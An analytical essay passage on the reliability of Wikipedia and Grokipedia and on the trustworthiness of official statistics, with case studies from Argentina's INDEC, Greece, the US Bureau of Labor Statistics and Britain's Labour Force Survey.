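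Articles stay stable largely because undoing a change is easier than making one last. This also protects long-standing mistakes when the person who wants to fix them cannot persuade other editors, and it favours people who know the rules and have plenty of time.

Few readers check the sources themselves. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues reported in 2020 that readers of English Wikipedia clicked on a reference about once in every 300 page views. Like the readers of Ochs's *New York Times*, they rely on someone else to check, but on Wikipedia that person is a volunteer who may not have done so yet.

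### The *Nature* comparison

For about four months in 2005, Wikipedia's biography of the journalist John Seigenthaler falsely linked him to the assassinations of John and Robert Kennedy. He attacked the site in *USA Today* that November. Two weeks later, *Nature* published a test of whether such failures were typical. Unlike Einbinder in his audit of *Britannica*, the journal's news staff chose a range of science topics in advance. They took the entries from the websites of Wikipedia and *Britannica*, sent 50 pairs to specialists without telling them which was which, and received 42 usable reviews.

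| | Wikipedia | *Britannica* |
|---|---|---|
| **All errors, omissions and misleading statements** | 162 | 123 |
| **Average per article** | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| **Serious errors, such as misinterpreting an important concept** | 4 | 4 |

The worst pair of entries was on the chemist Dmitri Mendeleev. The historian Michael Gordin found 19 errors in Wikipedia's entry and 8 in *Britannica*'s. The introductory line of the article reporting the comparison still said that Wikipedia "comes close" to *Britannica* in accuracy.

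In *Fatally Flawed* (2006), Encyclopædia Britannica called the study worthless and demanded a retraction. *Nature* (2006) refused and answered the complaints one by one in a second statement.

| *Britannica*'s objection | *Nature*'s reply |
|---|---|
| One reviewer saw only the 350-word introduction to a 6,000-word article on lipids, then complained of omissions | Staff used excerpts from both encyclopedias, and did not count omissions that nobody would expect a summary to cover |
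| Staff spliced two articles on the aldol reaction and added linking text | They combined entries when a search returned two, but this one may have confused the reviewer |
| Some of the text came from a yearbook and a student encyclopedia | The study compared what people found when they searched each website |
| Nobody checked the reviewers, one of whom "corrected" the right spelling of the Italian town Crotone | True, but they did not know which text was whose, so their mistakes affected both sides |
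| A third more errors is not "close" | The full figures were in the article, and readers could disagree |

*Britannica* disputed fewer than half of the 123 errors that reviewers attributed to it, leaving at least 62 unchallenged. Even if all its objections were right, its articles still averaged about one and a half errors each. Wikipedia would then have had up to 2.6 times as many, assuming the reviewers made no mistakes about it.

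*Nature* argued that the reviewers' mistakes would average out, which is only partly right. If reviewers had wrongly counted 50 errors in each encyclopedia, the gap would still be 39, but the true totals would be 112 and 73, so Wikipedia would have 53% more errors instead of 32%. False alarms spread in this way make two sources look more alike than they are. Hiding the encyclopedias' names also doesn't correct problems introduced when the staff spliced text together before review.

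The tie on serious errors is weak evidence. The study found only eight in total, so one encyclopedia's true rate could easily have been twice the other's. But it did show that *Britannica* contained errors despite expert editing, and that volunteers had written science articles that were not drastically worse. It did not cover politics or the biographies of living journalists.

### False claims and Irish judges

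*Nature* tested the articles at one moment, but their text changes constantly, so it also matters how quickly editors remove mistakes. In 2004 the media scholar Alex Halavais put 13 errors into Wikipedia, and editors fixed them all within hours. He had used a single account, though, so anyone who noticed one error could look up the rest. In a test published in 2008, the philosopher P. D. Magnus made the errors harder to trace by adding 36 false claims to articles about dead philosophers, a few at a time and from different internet addresses. Editors removed between a third and a half within 48 hours, and Magnus then removed the rest.

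The errors editors miss matter more than these figures suggest. Suppose vandals add ten errors a day to a group of articles, and editors remove nine within an hour but miss the tenth for 100 days. At any moment the articles will contain about 100 missed errors and, on average, fewer than one of the others. So even if editors remove most vandalism quickly, nearly all the errors readers see can be old ones, like the claim about Seigenthaler.

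Even judges seem to use Wikipedia. Neil Thompson, Brian Flanagan and colleagues had law students write more than 150 articles about decisions of the Irish Supreme Court, then put a random half on Wikipedia and held back the rest. They reported in 2022 that having an article increased a decision's citations in later judgments by more than 20%. The increase came from the High Court, where judges have heavier caseloads, not from the courts above it. The wording of some judgments also resembled that of the articles.

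The researchers chose at random which half of the articles to publish, so the importance of particular cases cannot explain the difference. The study does not show that any judge got the law wrong, and the students' articles may have been good. But when a judge takes an argument from Wikipedia without saying so, the losing side cannot challenge the source as it could challenge an expert witness.

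### How the meaning of neutrality changed

Wikipedia's early editors took neutrality to mean describing a controversy without taking a side, so they would have objected to an article whose opening sentence called homeopathy pseudoscientific. A typical page on disputed science gave the claims of advocates and then those of critics, even when nearly all scientists agreed with the critics.

The political scientist Sverrir Steinsson traced this change by reading the opening sections of 63 articles on subjects linked to pseudoscience, conspiracy theories or extremism, as they stood at the end of each year up to 2020. He sorted them into five categories. In the first, the text treats a fringe view as normal, without criticism. In the third, it stresses the evidence against the view but includes its supporters' replies. In the fifth, it states in Wikipedia's own voice that the view is wrong. The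 articles moved towards the fifth category, and none moved the other way.

Steinsson's explanation is that editors who lost disputes left. Editors who opposed fringe views won some important early disputes, and Arbitration Committee rulings on climate change in 2005 and pseudoscience in 2006 mainly penalised prolific editors on the other side. Between 2005 and 2008, experienced editors wrote guidelines on reliable sources, fringe theories and medical evidence, which helped the anti-fringe editors win later arguments. The anti-fringe editors also gained experience, which made them more likely to become administrators, and they could share the work of reverting, while a lone opponent soon reached the limit on reverts. Some opponents broke the rules and were banned, while others gave up or adapted.

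By 2017 so many editors had left that those who remained passed a proposal to stop citing the *Daily Mail*, a British tabloid, for statements of fact. Editors had rejected similar proposals for years. Over the next four years, they restricted 38 more outlets.

To see whether this was true beyond the 63 articles, Steinsson tracked what editors did after voting in site-wide decisions on how to treat fringe subjects. Those on the pro-fringe side left at a higher rate. Much of the change happened before Donald Trump's election and the alarm about fake news in 2016, so those events cannot fully explain it. Newcomers are also an unlikely cause, since experienced editors usually made them conform or drove them away.

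Steinsson's categories measure how firmly an article rejects a fringe view, not how many of its statements are true. For homeopathy this makes little difference, because careful trials have found it works no better than a placebo, so the firmer article is also more reliable. But his sample also includes political subjects, where people disagree about what counts as fringe.

### Improvement or capture

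Sanger, who drafted the neutrality rule and left in 2002, thinks one faction took over an open project. DiResta sets out his case in *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, though she firmly opposes it. Sanger says Wikipedia has adopted a "GASP" (globalist, academic, secular and progressive) worldview. He wants editors to abolish their lists of banned sources and allow rival articles with declared viewpoints. He also wants the site's most powerful people to give their real names. Others share his view. RealClearPolitics' *Wikipedia's War on Neutrality* (2026) links to a *City Journal* essay that accuses a new history of the site of ignoring its "well-documented progressive bias".

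Steinsson and Sanger largely agree about the events. In both accounts, editors changed what neutrality meant, and the people who disliked the change lost. In Steinsson's account, the losing side included editors sympathetic to conservatism as well as those who believed in homeopathy. Once they had left, agreement among the remaining editors became weaker evidence that an article was right, because fewer people were there to object to a mistake that suited the majority's politics.

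The disagreement is over whether the winners were right, which can vary by article. The source rules are a good test because they determine what an article can say. If *The New York Times* calls something a conspiracy theory and the *New York Post* does not, editors who rate only the *Times* as reliable can state as fact that it is one. Under the older approach, they would have attributed one view to each paper.

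Sanger's side regards these ratings as political, but the psychologists Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in 2019 that both Republicans and Democrats trusted mainstream news outlets far more than hyperpartisan and fake ones. With the two parties given equal weight, their ratings closely matched those of professional fact-checkers. This supports Wikipedia's editors on the worst sources but is less help with borderline cases such as the *Post*. For those, Wales suggests a test that does not depend on a paper's politics. He says in the interview *Wikipedia, Ref-Working, and the Battle Over Reality* (DiResta, Wales and Patja, 2025) that every source makes mistakes and that editors look at how openly it corrects them.

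There is also some evidence of a slant in the articles themselves. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) cites a 2024 analysis by David Rozado for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank. Rozado found a mild to moderate tendency for Wikipedia to describe right-of-centre public figures more negatively than left-of-centre ones. Sanger's view would explain this, but so would accurate reporting if the right-of-centre figures had been in more trouble.

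Sanger's proposal for rival articles would be most useful on questions of values, such as abortion, where no source can show that one side is correct. On questions of fact, it would remove editors' main reason to persuade their opponents, because each side could write its own page. Readers could then pick the page they already agreed with.

In June 2026 Wikipedia blocked Sanger, as reported in News Radio 570 WWNC's *Wikipedia Blocks Co-Founder Larry Sanger After Bias Reform Campaign* (2026). Whatever the reason, the block removed another dissenter from the site's discussions.

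### Croatian Wikipedia

The Croatian edition has the same core rules as the English one, but for about a decade a small group of nationalist administrators controlled it. Its articles played down the crimes of the Ustaše, the fascist movement that ruled Croatia during the Second World War. The article on Jasenovac, where the regime murdered tens of thousands of Serbs, Jews and Roma, called it a collection and labour camp. In 2013 Croatia's education minister told students not to rely on the site.

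The administrators interpreted the rules, judged the sources and blocked editors who objected. Many of these critics left, which strengthened the group's hold. Steinsson describes the same process on the English site, but with the opposite result, so the departure of the losers cannot alone make an encyclopedia more reliable. Reliability depends on who wins the early disputes and on whether enough other people are watching.

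Very few people were watching the Croatian site. Speakers of closely related languages were split among Croatian, Serbian, Bosnian and Serbo-Croatian editions, so each had a small community. Change came from outside the Croatian community in November 2020, when editors from across Wikipedia's language editions banned the most prominent of the administrators. The next year the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs the sites, published an outside expert's report on what had gone wrong. The case partly supports Sanger's general worry, because it shows that a faction can capture a Wikipedia and keep it for years while citing the neutrality rule.

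### Political pressure on the editors

American politicians took up the complaints about bias in 2025. In August two Republican members of the House of Representatives, James Comer and Nancy Mace, wrote to the Foundation about alleged manipulation of articles and asked for the names and IP addresses of editors whom the Arbitration Committee had disciplined. Techdirt's *House Republicans Want To Doxx Wikipedia Editors Over Bogus ‘Bias’ Complaints* (2025) argues that Congress has no constitutional power to investigate a private website's editorial decisions. Senator Ted Cruz has also pressed the Foundation about bias. DiResta describes a wider campaign against Wikipedia's rules on sources.

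The politicians' one reasonable concern is that readers cannot tell whether a pseudonymous editor works for a foreign government. But publishing editors' names can put them in danger. In 2022 Belarusian police arrested the editor Mark Bernstein after a pro-government channel revealed his identity and accused him of spreading false information about the war in Ukraine. Volunteers who fear that a hostile official may learn their names have good reason to avoid political articles, and those who keep editing them may not be the most impartial.

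### Grokipedia

On 27 October 2025 Elon Musk, who calls Wikipedia "Wokepedia", launched a competitor, Grokipedia, through his company xAI. It opened with 885,279 articles that xAI's language model, Grok, had written or adapted. Readers can suggest corrections, which Grok accepts or rejects.

Triedman and Mantzarlis downloaded almost all of Grokipedia in its first week and compared it with Wikipedia in *What did Elon change?* (2025). They found that 56% of the articles carried a notice that they came from Wikipedia. Some of the rest were also copies, including one on an Indian power station that repeated Wikipedia's typing error, "Commissioned on 1996". Agreement between the two encyclopedias is therefore often not independent evidence that a claim is true. The encyclopedias differed more in the sources they cited, which the researchers sorted using Wikipedia editors' reliability ratings.

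| | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| **Citations to "generally reliable" sources** | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| **Citations to "generally unreliable" sources** | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| **Articles that cite a blacklisted source** | 0.6% | 5.5% |

Wikipedia was bound to do well when judged by its own editors' standards, and Triedman is a part-time contractor for the Wikimedia Foundation's commercial arm. But scores that combine several outside ratings gave a similar result. Grokipedia also cited the neo-Nazi site Stormfront 42 times, which is hard to defend under any rating system.

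A poor source can still be right, so it also helps to ask someone who knows the facts. Bill Adair, who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact, checked the Wikipedia and Grokipedia articles about himself in *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* (2026). He found no errors in Wikipedia's 700 words and 32 in Grokipedia's 5,600, despite a label saying that Grok had checked the facts. Only seven of the 32 were outright inventions. A second Grokipedia article merged him with a baseball player of the same name who died in 2002. Adair still thinks Wikipedia's editors could learn from Grokipedia, because it included details that their article lacked, and he faults Wikipedia's article for leaving out any criticism of his work.

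One biography is a small sample, but others have found the same kind of mix-up. Saeed and Razniewski's *LLMpedia* (2026) describes a Grokipedia article that confuses a politician with a basketball player. They rated 79.1% of Grokipedia's claims as true and 1.8% as false, compared with 86.0% and 0.8% for their own AI encyclopedia. They did not report the same figures for Wikipedia, so their test cannot show whether Grokipedia or Wikipedia is more accurate.

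Musk's main promise was that Grokipedia would be less biased. In *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, Koch and Posztos (2026) tested this with the biographies of 1,614 American politicians. A program estimated, sentence by sentence, how likely the author was to support conservatives or liberals. Wikipedia says that Mike DeWine, the governor of Ohio, signed a law banning most abortions. Grokipedia adds that he is a "longstanding pro-life advocate", which raised the program's estimated probability that the author was a conservative from almost zero to almost one.

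For the 1,022 politicians who had voted in Congress, Koch and Posztos compared each biography's lean with a standard score of the person's voting record, which runs from about −1 for the most liberal to 1 for the most conservative. The more conservative the politician, the more conservative the author seemed on both sites, but the slope was 0.44 on Grokipedia and 0.21 on Wikipedia. The difference between the two sites fits a simple formula:

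shift to the right = 0.067 + 0.227 × voting score

A Republican with a score of 0.5 therefore gets a biography about 0.18 further right than on Wikipedia. The shift is zero at a score of about −0.3, and Democrats with lower scores get biographies that lean further left. Koch and Posztos conclude that Grokipedia exaggerates everyone's politics and does not favour a party. Politicians whom Musk's campaign group had supported got no significant extra help. But by the same formula, a politician exactly in the centre also moves 0.067 to the right, which exaggeration alone does not explain.

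The program cannot always distinguish an author taking a side from an author describing one, so some of the difference may come from Grokipedia's articles including more about politicians' views. Vlahos and colleagues instead asked four AI models, including Grok, to rate articles on 1,394 government members from many countries. The models judged 39% of Grokipedia's articles and 30% of Wikipedia's to be biased, mostly in the politician's favour. Grokipedia's articles were more favourable to politicians from parties on the economic right, and Wikipedia's to those from socially liberal parties. All four models rated Grokipedia as less neutral than Wikipedia, though the difference was smallest in Grok's ratings.

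No human checked these ratings, and the models varied widely in strictness. Claude rated 25% of the articles neutral, while DeepSeek rated 87% neutral. The instructions also used Wikipedia's definition of neutrality, although removing that definition from a sample of the tests left 86% of those ratings unchanged. A deeper problem is that language models learn partly from Wikipedia, so their standard for neutral writing may be based on its style.

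The two sites may be more alike outside American politics. *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (Hadad, Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2026) compared articles on US politics, geopolitics and conspiracy theories, and found little difference in how favourably the sites portrayed more than 75% of the people and groups in them. The clearest exceptions were in US politics, where Grokipedia's introductions contained more praise.

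Grokipedia has been less dependable at correcting text than at supplying it. DiResta found that her entry falsely said her research team had censored 22 million tweets. She reported the error, and it disappeared about two weeks later. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, found that the site later stopped acting on suggested edits but kept accepting them. According to PPC Land, 13,002 suggestions were waiting in August, and no article had changed since 24 April. Adair says updates resumed in late September. Wikipedia's editors can also ignore a complaint for months, but anyone can see that they have done so and make the correction themselves.

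### Fewer human readers

Wikipedia is losing readers to AI systems that use its articles. In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation reported that human visits had fallen by about 8% compared with the same months of 2024. It had not noticed the decline earlier because it had been counting some sophisticated bots as people. The Foundation blamed AI answers in search engines and chatbots, and young people's preference for social video. Gildersleve (2025) writes that AI tools are cannibalising both Wikipedia's content and its audience, and considers this a more serious challenge than Grokipedia.

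A fall of 8% matters more to Wikipedia than it would to a finished book, because Wikipedia still needs editors and recruits them from its readers. A person who gets the answer from a chatbot never sees the edit button. With fewer editors, mistakes would last longer and a faction could take over more easily, as one did on the Croatian Wikipedia. AI systems would then pass on the errors and distortions to people who had never visited the site.

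Wales doesn't want AI to write articles for readers directly, because it still makes things up. He would like it to help the volunteers with dull work, such as finding new sources to replace dead links in footnotes. A person would then judge whether each source supports the sentence. He also likes the notices at the top of some articles warning that editors dispute their neutrality, and wishes newspapers would print them. A chatbot can repeat a sentence from one of those articles without the notice.

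## How official statistics lost trust, and what restored it, 2007 to 2026

In 2007 Argentina's government took control of its national statistics institute, INDEC, and kept it until 2015, much as a few administrators took over the Croatian Wikipedia for about a decade. More money was at stake in Argentina, because the government owed about $50 billion on bonds whose payments rose with the official inflation rate.

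### How the government took over INDEC

Argentine inflation passed 12% in 2005, and the government did not want to slow the economy to bring it down. *Learning from Potentially Biased Statistics* (Cavallo, Cruces and Perez-Truglia, 2016) describes how officials began to press INDEC's staff in 2006. The officials asked which shops the price collectors visited, and they wanted the index to use prices from the government's price-control lists even when the shops did not stock those goods.

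Early in 2007 Argentina's government fired Graciela Bevacqua, the statistician in charge of the consumer price index, and replaced her with an assistant of the commerce secretary. The official monthly inflation rate fell from 1.1% in January to 0.4% in February. INDEC, the national statistics institute, stopped publishing several of the detailed series behind the index and announced changes of method that it never explained. Its employees told the public what had happened and later went on strike.

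The government also tried to suppress other inflation estimates. It pressed the provinces to alter their own price indexes or stop publishing them, though several refused. In 2011 it fined private economists who would not hand over their methods. A judge rejected the fines. Opposition members of Congress, who were immune from prosecution, started publishing an average of the private estimates. In independent indexes, annual inflation was about 10 percentage points above the official rate.

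### An index from supermarket websites

The economist Alberto Cavallo measured prices in Argentina from the United States, where the Argentine government could not fine him. From October 2007, his software recorded the price of every product on the website of the country's largest supermarket each day. *Online and official price indexes* (Cavallo, 2013) explains how he turned these prices into an index.

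He first took the geometric mean of the price changes in each category. If one brand of milk goes up by 21% and another stays the same, milk as a whole goes up by a factor of √(1.21 × 1) = 1.10, or 10%. He then averaged the categories using the weights in the official index, so milk counted for as much as it did in INDEC's own calculations.

A supermarket's website might be a poor guide to inflation, so Cavallo did the same in four other countries. His average annual rates up to March 2011 were close to the official rates everywhere except Argentina.

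| Country | Online index | Official index for the same goods |
|---|---|---|
| **Chile** | 3.0% | 3.2% |
| **Venezuela** | 27.4% | 29.4% |
| **Argentina** | 20.1% | 8.4% |

The false inflation rate also distorted other statistics. The official poverty rate for early 2011 was 9.9%, but Cavallo calculated 25.9% when he used online prices to work out what poor families had to pay for food.

### Can statistics be neutral?

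Norberto Itzcovich, a former director of INDEC, has argued that statistical neutrality is unattainable. He is right that somebody has to decide which goods an index covers and how much each one counts. American unions and officials disagreed about these choices in 1944, and neither side was dishonest. An index can also be biased without anyone cheating. Ricardo Reis, in a comment on Cavallo and colleagues, points out that the US consumer price index overstates the rise in the cost of living, partly because people switch to cheaper goods. Few economists call this fraud.

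Cavallo tested whether a choice of method could explain INDEC's low inflation figures. He tried using a second supermarket with richer customers, then only goods under price controls, then a basket of 45 basic foods matched to one of INDEC's. Large gaps remained each time. Dividing the online rate by three reproduced the official rate best. His method was also unlikely to be biased against left-wing governments, since it came close to the official rate in Venezuela, whose government was an ally of Argentina's.

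The other independent indexes also agreed with Cavallo's. This is slightly weaker evidence than it looks, because the index published by Bevacqua's think tank took its figures for 2007 partly from a provincial index and possibly from Cavallo's company.

Itzcovich's argument therefore does not excuse what INDEC did. If methods are political, there is even more reason to publish them. Statisticians have to make choices, but they can make them before they know the result, publish them, and keep to them when the result is embarrassing. INDEC changed its methods after inflation had become a political problem and kept the changes secret.

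### How far Argentines believed the official rate

Surveys showed that Argentine households soon came to expect inflation close to the independent estimates. In December 2012 Cavallo and colleagues ran an experiment with 3,138 adults to find out whether people were ignoring INDEC altogether or using its figures and correcting them.

Each participant outside the control group read one sentence giving an annual inflation rate of about 10%, 20% or 30%. The sentence attributed the rate either to an official INDEC indicator or to an unofficial one from consultants and research centres. Participants then estimated inflation over the past year. The table gives their average answers. The control group, which read no figure, gave an average estimate of 28.3%.

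| Rate shown | From an official source | From an unofficial source |
|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 28.6% | 26.4% |
| **20%** | 33.6% | 28.9% |
| **30%** | 42.1% | 34.8% |

People took INDEC's figures into account, since a higher official figure led to higher answers. They treated an official 10% almost exactly like an unofficial 20%, and an official 20% much like an unofficial 30%. They seem to have added about 10 points to the official rate, roughly the amount the government was hiding.

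About 61% of the participants had a college degree or similar qualification, compared with 16% of Argentina's population, and only 24% had voted for the president, Cristina Kirchner, who had won 54% of the vote. The sample therefore included few of the people most likely to trust INDEC, though the researchers found a similar pattern when they reweighted it to match the country. Their earlier work also suggests that only about half of the reaction in such experiments is genuine learning, because people tend to give answers close to any number they have just seen. This tendency would exaggerate the effect of each figure, but it does not easily explain why the source mattered.

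Another problem is that the researchers took their three official rates from different measures. INDEC reported that consumer prices had risen by 10%, but its price measure for the whole economy showed about 20%, and its wage figures about 30%. The participants did not know which measure they were reading. Stefan Nagel, who also commented on the paper, thinks the experiment worked only if people wrongly assumed that every official figure was for consumer prices.

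The UCLA Anderson Review's title, *Citizens Are Not Fooled by Fake Statistics*, draws a broad lesson from the study. But Argentines had unusual help, because INDEC's own staff had exposed the manipulation and newspapers were printing rival figures. Nagel cites a case from Ecuador, where a software error produced wrong inflation figures for several months. People had no reason to suspect the figures, and the error substantially affected their expectations.

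Argentines were also poor at measuring inflation themselves. In 2013 the researchers asked shoppers leaving a supermarket how much the prices of the goods they had just bought had risen over the past year. The shoppers greatly overestimated the increases. They remembered similar increases for price-controlled goods, which had risen by 1.9% on average, and for other goods, which had risen by 21.7%. Argentines could correct a biased statistic if they had an honest one to compare it with, but they could not have produced a reliable figure themselves.

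Suspicion protected Argentines from a false inflation figure, but it can also lead people to correct statistics that are not biased. In an American survey, the 32% of respondents who distrusted the official inflation figures expected inflation of 6.4% on average, compared with 4.2% among everyone else. Yet economists think the American index, if anything, overstates inflation.

Argentina's government could gain from the false figures even if nobody believed them. Nagel calculates that understating inflation by 10 points reduced what it owed bondholders by about $5 billion a year. Investors noticed, and the apparent return they demanded on these bonds, after subtracting official inflation, rose from about 5% in 2007 to nearly 15% in 2008, an increase about the size of the bias. The government probably gained less than Nagel's figure suggests. Cavallo and colleagues add that its own pension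 funds held most of the bonds, and that it had to pay much higher interest on new loans.

### How INDEC recovered

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) requires its members to supply accurate data. It found Argentina in breach of this duty in July 2011 and censured it on 1 February 2013, its first censure of any country over inaccurate data (IMF, 2016). Argentina's economy minister, Hernán Lorenzino, promised a new price index but accused the Fund of punishing countries that ignored its prescriptions (MercoPress, *Argentina lashes back at the IMF but announces new CPI*, 2013).

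INDEC introduced a new price index in January 2014. According to Cavallo, the government had realised it needed better figures to borrow again. The new index roughly matched the independent ones at first but fell behind them within months. In 2015 the IMF found that Argentina was still not fully complying. Pressure from abroad had led to a new index, but INDEC's statisticians did not control it.

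The election of Mauricio Macri, an opposition politician, did more. He became president in December 2015 and declared a "national statistical emergency". INDEC's new managers suspended the price index and brought Bevacqua back. In January she said a new index would take eight months, and in February she lost her job again, so the change of government had not made statisticians' jobs much safer.

Argentina now had no official inflation figure. Cavallo and Bertolotto (2016), in *Serie completa de inflación de Argentina de 1943 a 2016*, filled the gap by combining INDEC's figures up to 2006, an index from the province of San Luis for most of 2007, and online prices after that. They acknowledge that rents, medical treatment and education are hard to price online. Cavallo's supermarket index had also used INDEC's weights, which shows how much a private index can depend on official data. MIT Sloan's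 *What happens when US economic data becomes unreliable* similarly concludes that private data can complement official US statistics but not fully replace them.

INDEC published its first new figure in June 2016. It showed prices rising by 4.2% in a single month, an unflattering result for Macri. The IMF approved INDEC's methods and lifted its censure on 9 November, within a year of the election, but INDEC needed longer to build a track record. Americas Quarterly's *Argentina’s Return to Honest Accounting Is More Than Just Numbers* notes that *The Economist*, which had dropped INDEC's index in 2012, was still not using it, mainly because the new series was too short. Cavallo's website, Inflación Verdadera ("true inflation"), kept publishing its own Argentine index until February 2018.

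### The prosecution of Andreas Georgiou

Greek governments had also published misleading figures, in their case about borrowing. In October 2009 a new government announced that the year's deficit would be about 12.5% of national output. Its predecessor had forecast 3.7%. Andreas Georgiou, a Greek economist who had spent two decades at the IMF, took over the country's statistical office in August 2010. That November he put the 2009 deficit at 15.4%. The European Union's statistical office, Eurostat, had repeatedly refused to vouch for Greek figures, but it accepted his without reservation.

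Critics, including a member of the statistical office's board, accused Georgiou of inflating the deficit to justify the spending cuts that Greece's creditors demanded. The timing weakens the accusation, because Greece had agreed to its first bailout in May 2010, three months before he started. Prosecutors still charged him in 2013. Judges dismissed the charge more than once, but other prosecutors revived it, and the case did not end until 2019.

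In 2017 a court convicted Georgiou on a lesser charge, publishing the deficit without asking the office's board to vote on it, and gave him a two-year suspended sentence. The European code of practice for statistics makes the head of the office solely responsible for such decisions, so that nobody can bargain over a figure. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Greece had denied him a fair trial, because its highest court had not explained why it refused to refer his argument about European law to the EU's own court.

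Georgiou's figures deserved more trust than the ones they replaced, yet he suffered more for them than anyone did for the earlier errors. A successor who has to publish an unwelcome figure will remember how he was treated. Under the UN principles of 1994, governments should leave methods to professionals, but the principles gave him no protection in a Greek court.

### The dismissal of Erika McEntarfer

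On 1 August 2025 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported weak job growth for July and cut its estimates for May and June by a total of 258,000 jobs. Later that day Donald Trump fired the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, and wrote that the figures were "RIGGED" to make him look bad. Nixon's aides had quietly sidelined Bureau officials in 1971.

Revisions like these are normal. The Bureau asks a large sample of employers each month how many people are on their payrolls, and publishes an estimate before all of them have answered. It revises the estimate twice as late replies come in, and once a year it checks the total against tax records that cover nearly every employer. The Bureau could avoid most revisions by waiting, but businesses and the central bank would then have to make decisions without recent figures.

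The cut of 258,000 was large, but not unheard of. In *The Value of Reliable Statistics*, Bloom, Groshen and colleagues (2026) ranked it 28th among the 482 jobs reports since 1985 that revised earlier months. The average revision, up or down, was about 79,000.

Trump also accused McEntarfer of exaggerating job growth to help Kamala Harris in the 2024 election, citing figures of 818,000 and 112,000. Both were downward corrections to earlier job counts. The Bureau published the first in August 2024 and the second four days before the election, when bad news about jobs could hurt Harris and a week's delay could have helped her.

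Trump's first choice to replace McEntarfer was E. J. Antoni, a conservative economist who had criticised the Bureau. *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner* (Mutikani, 2026) reports that Trump withdrew the nomination after some Republicans objected. A career official ran the Bureau in the meantime. The Bureau kept publishing unwelcome news, including monthly job losses, and nobody has found evidence that anyone altered the data.

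### Estimating what the dismissal cost

Bloom and colleagues estimate that the dismissal cost the US economy about $20 billion. They start from an index of economic policy uncertainty, which is based on how often American newspapers publish articles containing words related to the economy, policy and uncertainty.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the average index in the weeks before and after the dismissal | 378.0 − 251.2 | 126.8 points |
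| Remove the effect that the job revisions would normally have | 126.8 − 8.4 | 118.4 points |
| Keep the share of news articles on uncertainty that mentioned McEntarfer or the Bureau | 118.4 × 47/253 | 22.0 points |
| Apply earlier research, in which a 90-point rise lasting a month cut industrial production by 1.1% | 22.0/90 × 1.1% | 0.27% |
| Adjust from a month to a week | 0.27% × 12/52 | 0.06% |
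| Multiply by annual output of $31.1 trillion | 0.062% × $31.1 trillion | $19.3 billion |

The paper concludes that the loss of trust cost about $25 for every dollar of the Bureau's $704 million annual budget.

The weakest part is the comparison of one week with the next, because anything else that worried people in early August also raised the index. Adriana Kugler, a governor of the Federal Reserve, announced her resignation on the afternoon of the dismissal, and Trump had ordered new tariffs on dozens of countries the evening before. The third step is meant to remove the effects of such events, but it assumes that each one caused uncertainty in proportion to the number of articles about it. When the researchers divided the rise only between McEntarfer's dismissal and Kugler's resignation, they estimated the cost at $73 billion.

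A single event also can't show how far the index would have moved without the dismissal. The index had risen more around four earlier jobs reports, when no president fired a commissioner. It doesn't measure trust either, since front-page news of a dismissal would raise it even if no investor changed their mind about the Bureau's figures.

The conversion into dollars is also doubtful. Factories and mines react more strongly to bad news than most of the economy, so a fall in industrial production is a poor measure of the fall in total output. The same earlier research found that employment fell by only 0.35%. Using that figure instead gives a cost of about $6 billion.

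Bloom and colleagues consider their estimate conservative because doubts about the Bureau may have lasted much longer than a week and its statistics have many other uses. Both points are reasonable, but neither makes the comparison sound. Readers should know that Erica Groshen is a former commissioner of the Bureau and that Nicholas Bloom helped create the uncertainty index. The Argentine bond market is better evidence of what lost trust costs, because investors were risking their own money. The researchers acknowledge that investors in the United States kept trading on the Bureau's figures.

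### Britain's Labour Force Survey

Official figures can also become unreliable without political interference. Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) measures unemployment with its Labour Force Survey, which asks a random sample of households about their work. Before the Covid pandemic, about 40% of the households it approached took part, but by 2023 only 17% did. The ONS withdrew the survey's estimates that October and brought them back in February 2024, labelled "in development".

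A low response rate matters most when the people who reply differ from those who don't, as the *Literary Digest* found in 1936. Suppose 75% of adults have jobs. If 79% of workers and 83% of everyone else answer a survey, 74.1% of the replies will come from workers, which is close to the true share. If only 16% of workers and 20% of everyone else answer, that figure falls to 70.6%. The two groups' response rates differ by four percentage points in both cases, but the error is about five times as large when few people reply. Statisticians can correct some of this error by adjusting for age, sex and region, but they can't adjust for differences they don't observe.

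In November 2024 the Resolution Foundation, a British think tank, estimated that the Labour Force Survey, run by the Office for National Statistics (ONS), was missing about 930,000 workers. The governor of the Bank of England complained that the poor data made it harder to set interest rates. A review by Robert Devereux, a retired senior civil servant, blamed most of the trouble with economic statistics on the ONS's management, and nobody found that ministers had changed the figures.

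The ONS was still independent, but the quality of its statistics had fallen, and it needed more interviewers, better management and a new survey. None of these would have helped INDEC, whose staff already knew how to measure prices, while Argentina's government decided what it could publish. The ONS also told people not to rely on its estimates, so they could still believe what it said about them and use payroll tax records instead. INDEC's users had to learn that its figures were wrong from dismissed staff and supermarket websites.

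### Staff cuts and a new commissioner in Washington

A loss of quality can also put independence at risk. An agency with too few staff or replies may have to make larger revisions, which a politician can then present as evidence of fraud. The US Bureau is exposed to this risk because it lost many experienced economists and statisticians in the layoffs and resignations of 2025, and more than a third of its senior posts were vacant at the start of 2026, according to Mutikani. *Staffing cuts are leaving federal statistical agencies stretched thin* (Heckman, 2026) reports that the Census Bureau has also suffered, and that experts expect the lost expertise to take time to replace.

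Some of the damage is already visible. In 2025 the Bureau of Labor Statistics collected fewer consumer prices and stopped publishing about 350 of its producer price indexes. A 43-day government shutdown then prevented it from measuring unemployment in October, the first month it had ever missed. The administration had also disbanded the outside committees that advised the Bureau on its methods.

On 7 August 2026 the Senate confirmed Brett Matsumoto as commissioner by 51 votes to 47. The vote covered dozens of nominees at once, so the narrow margin is weak evidence of what senators thought of him. Matsumoto is an expert on inflation who joined the Bureau in 2015 and was on leave at the White House when Trump chose him. Groshen welcomed the choice of an insider who had no history of political writing. Matsumoto promised that career staff would approve any change of method, and that the Bureau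 would announce it in advance and publish the research behind it, the opposite of what INDEC did in 2007.

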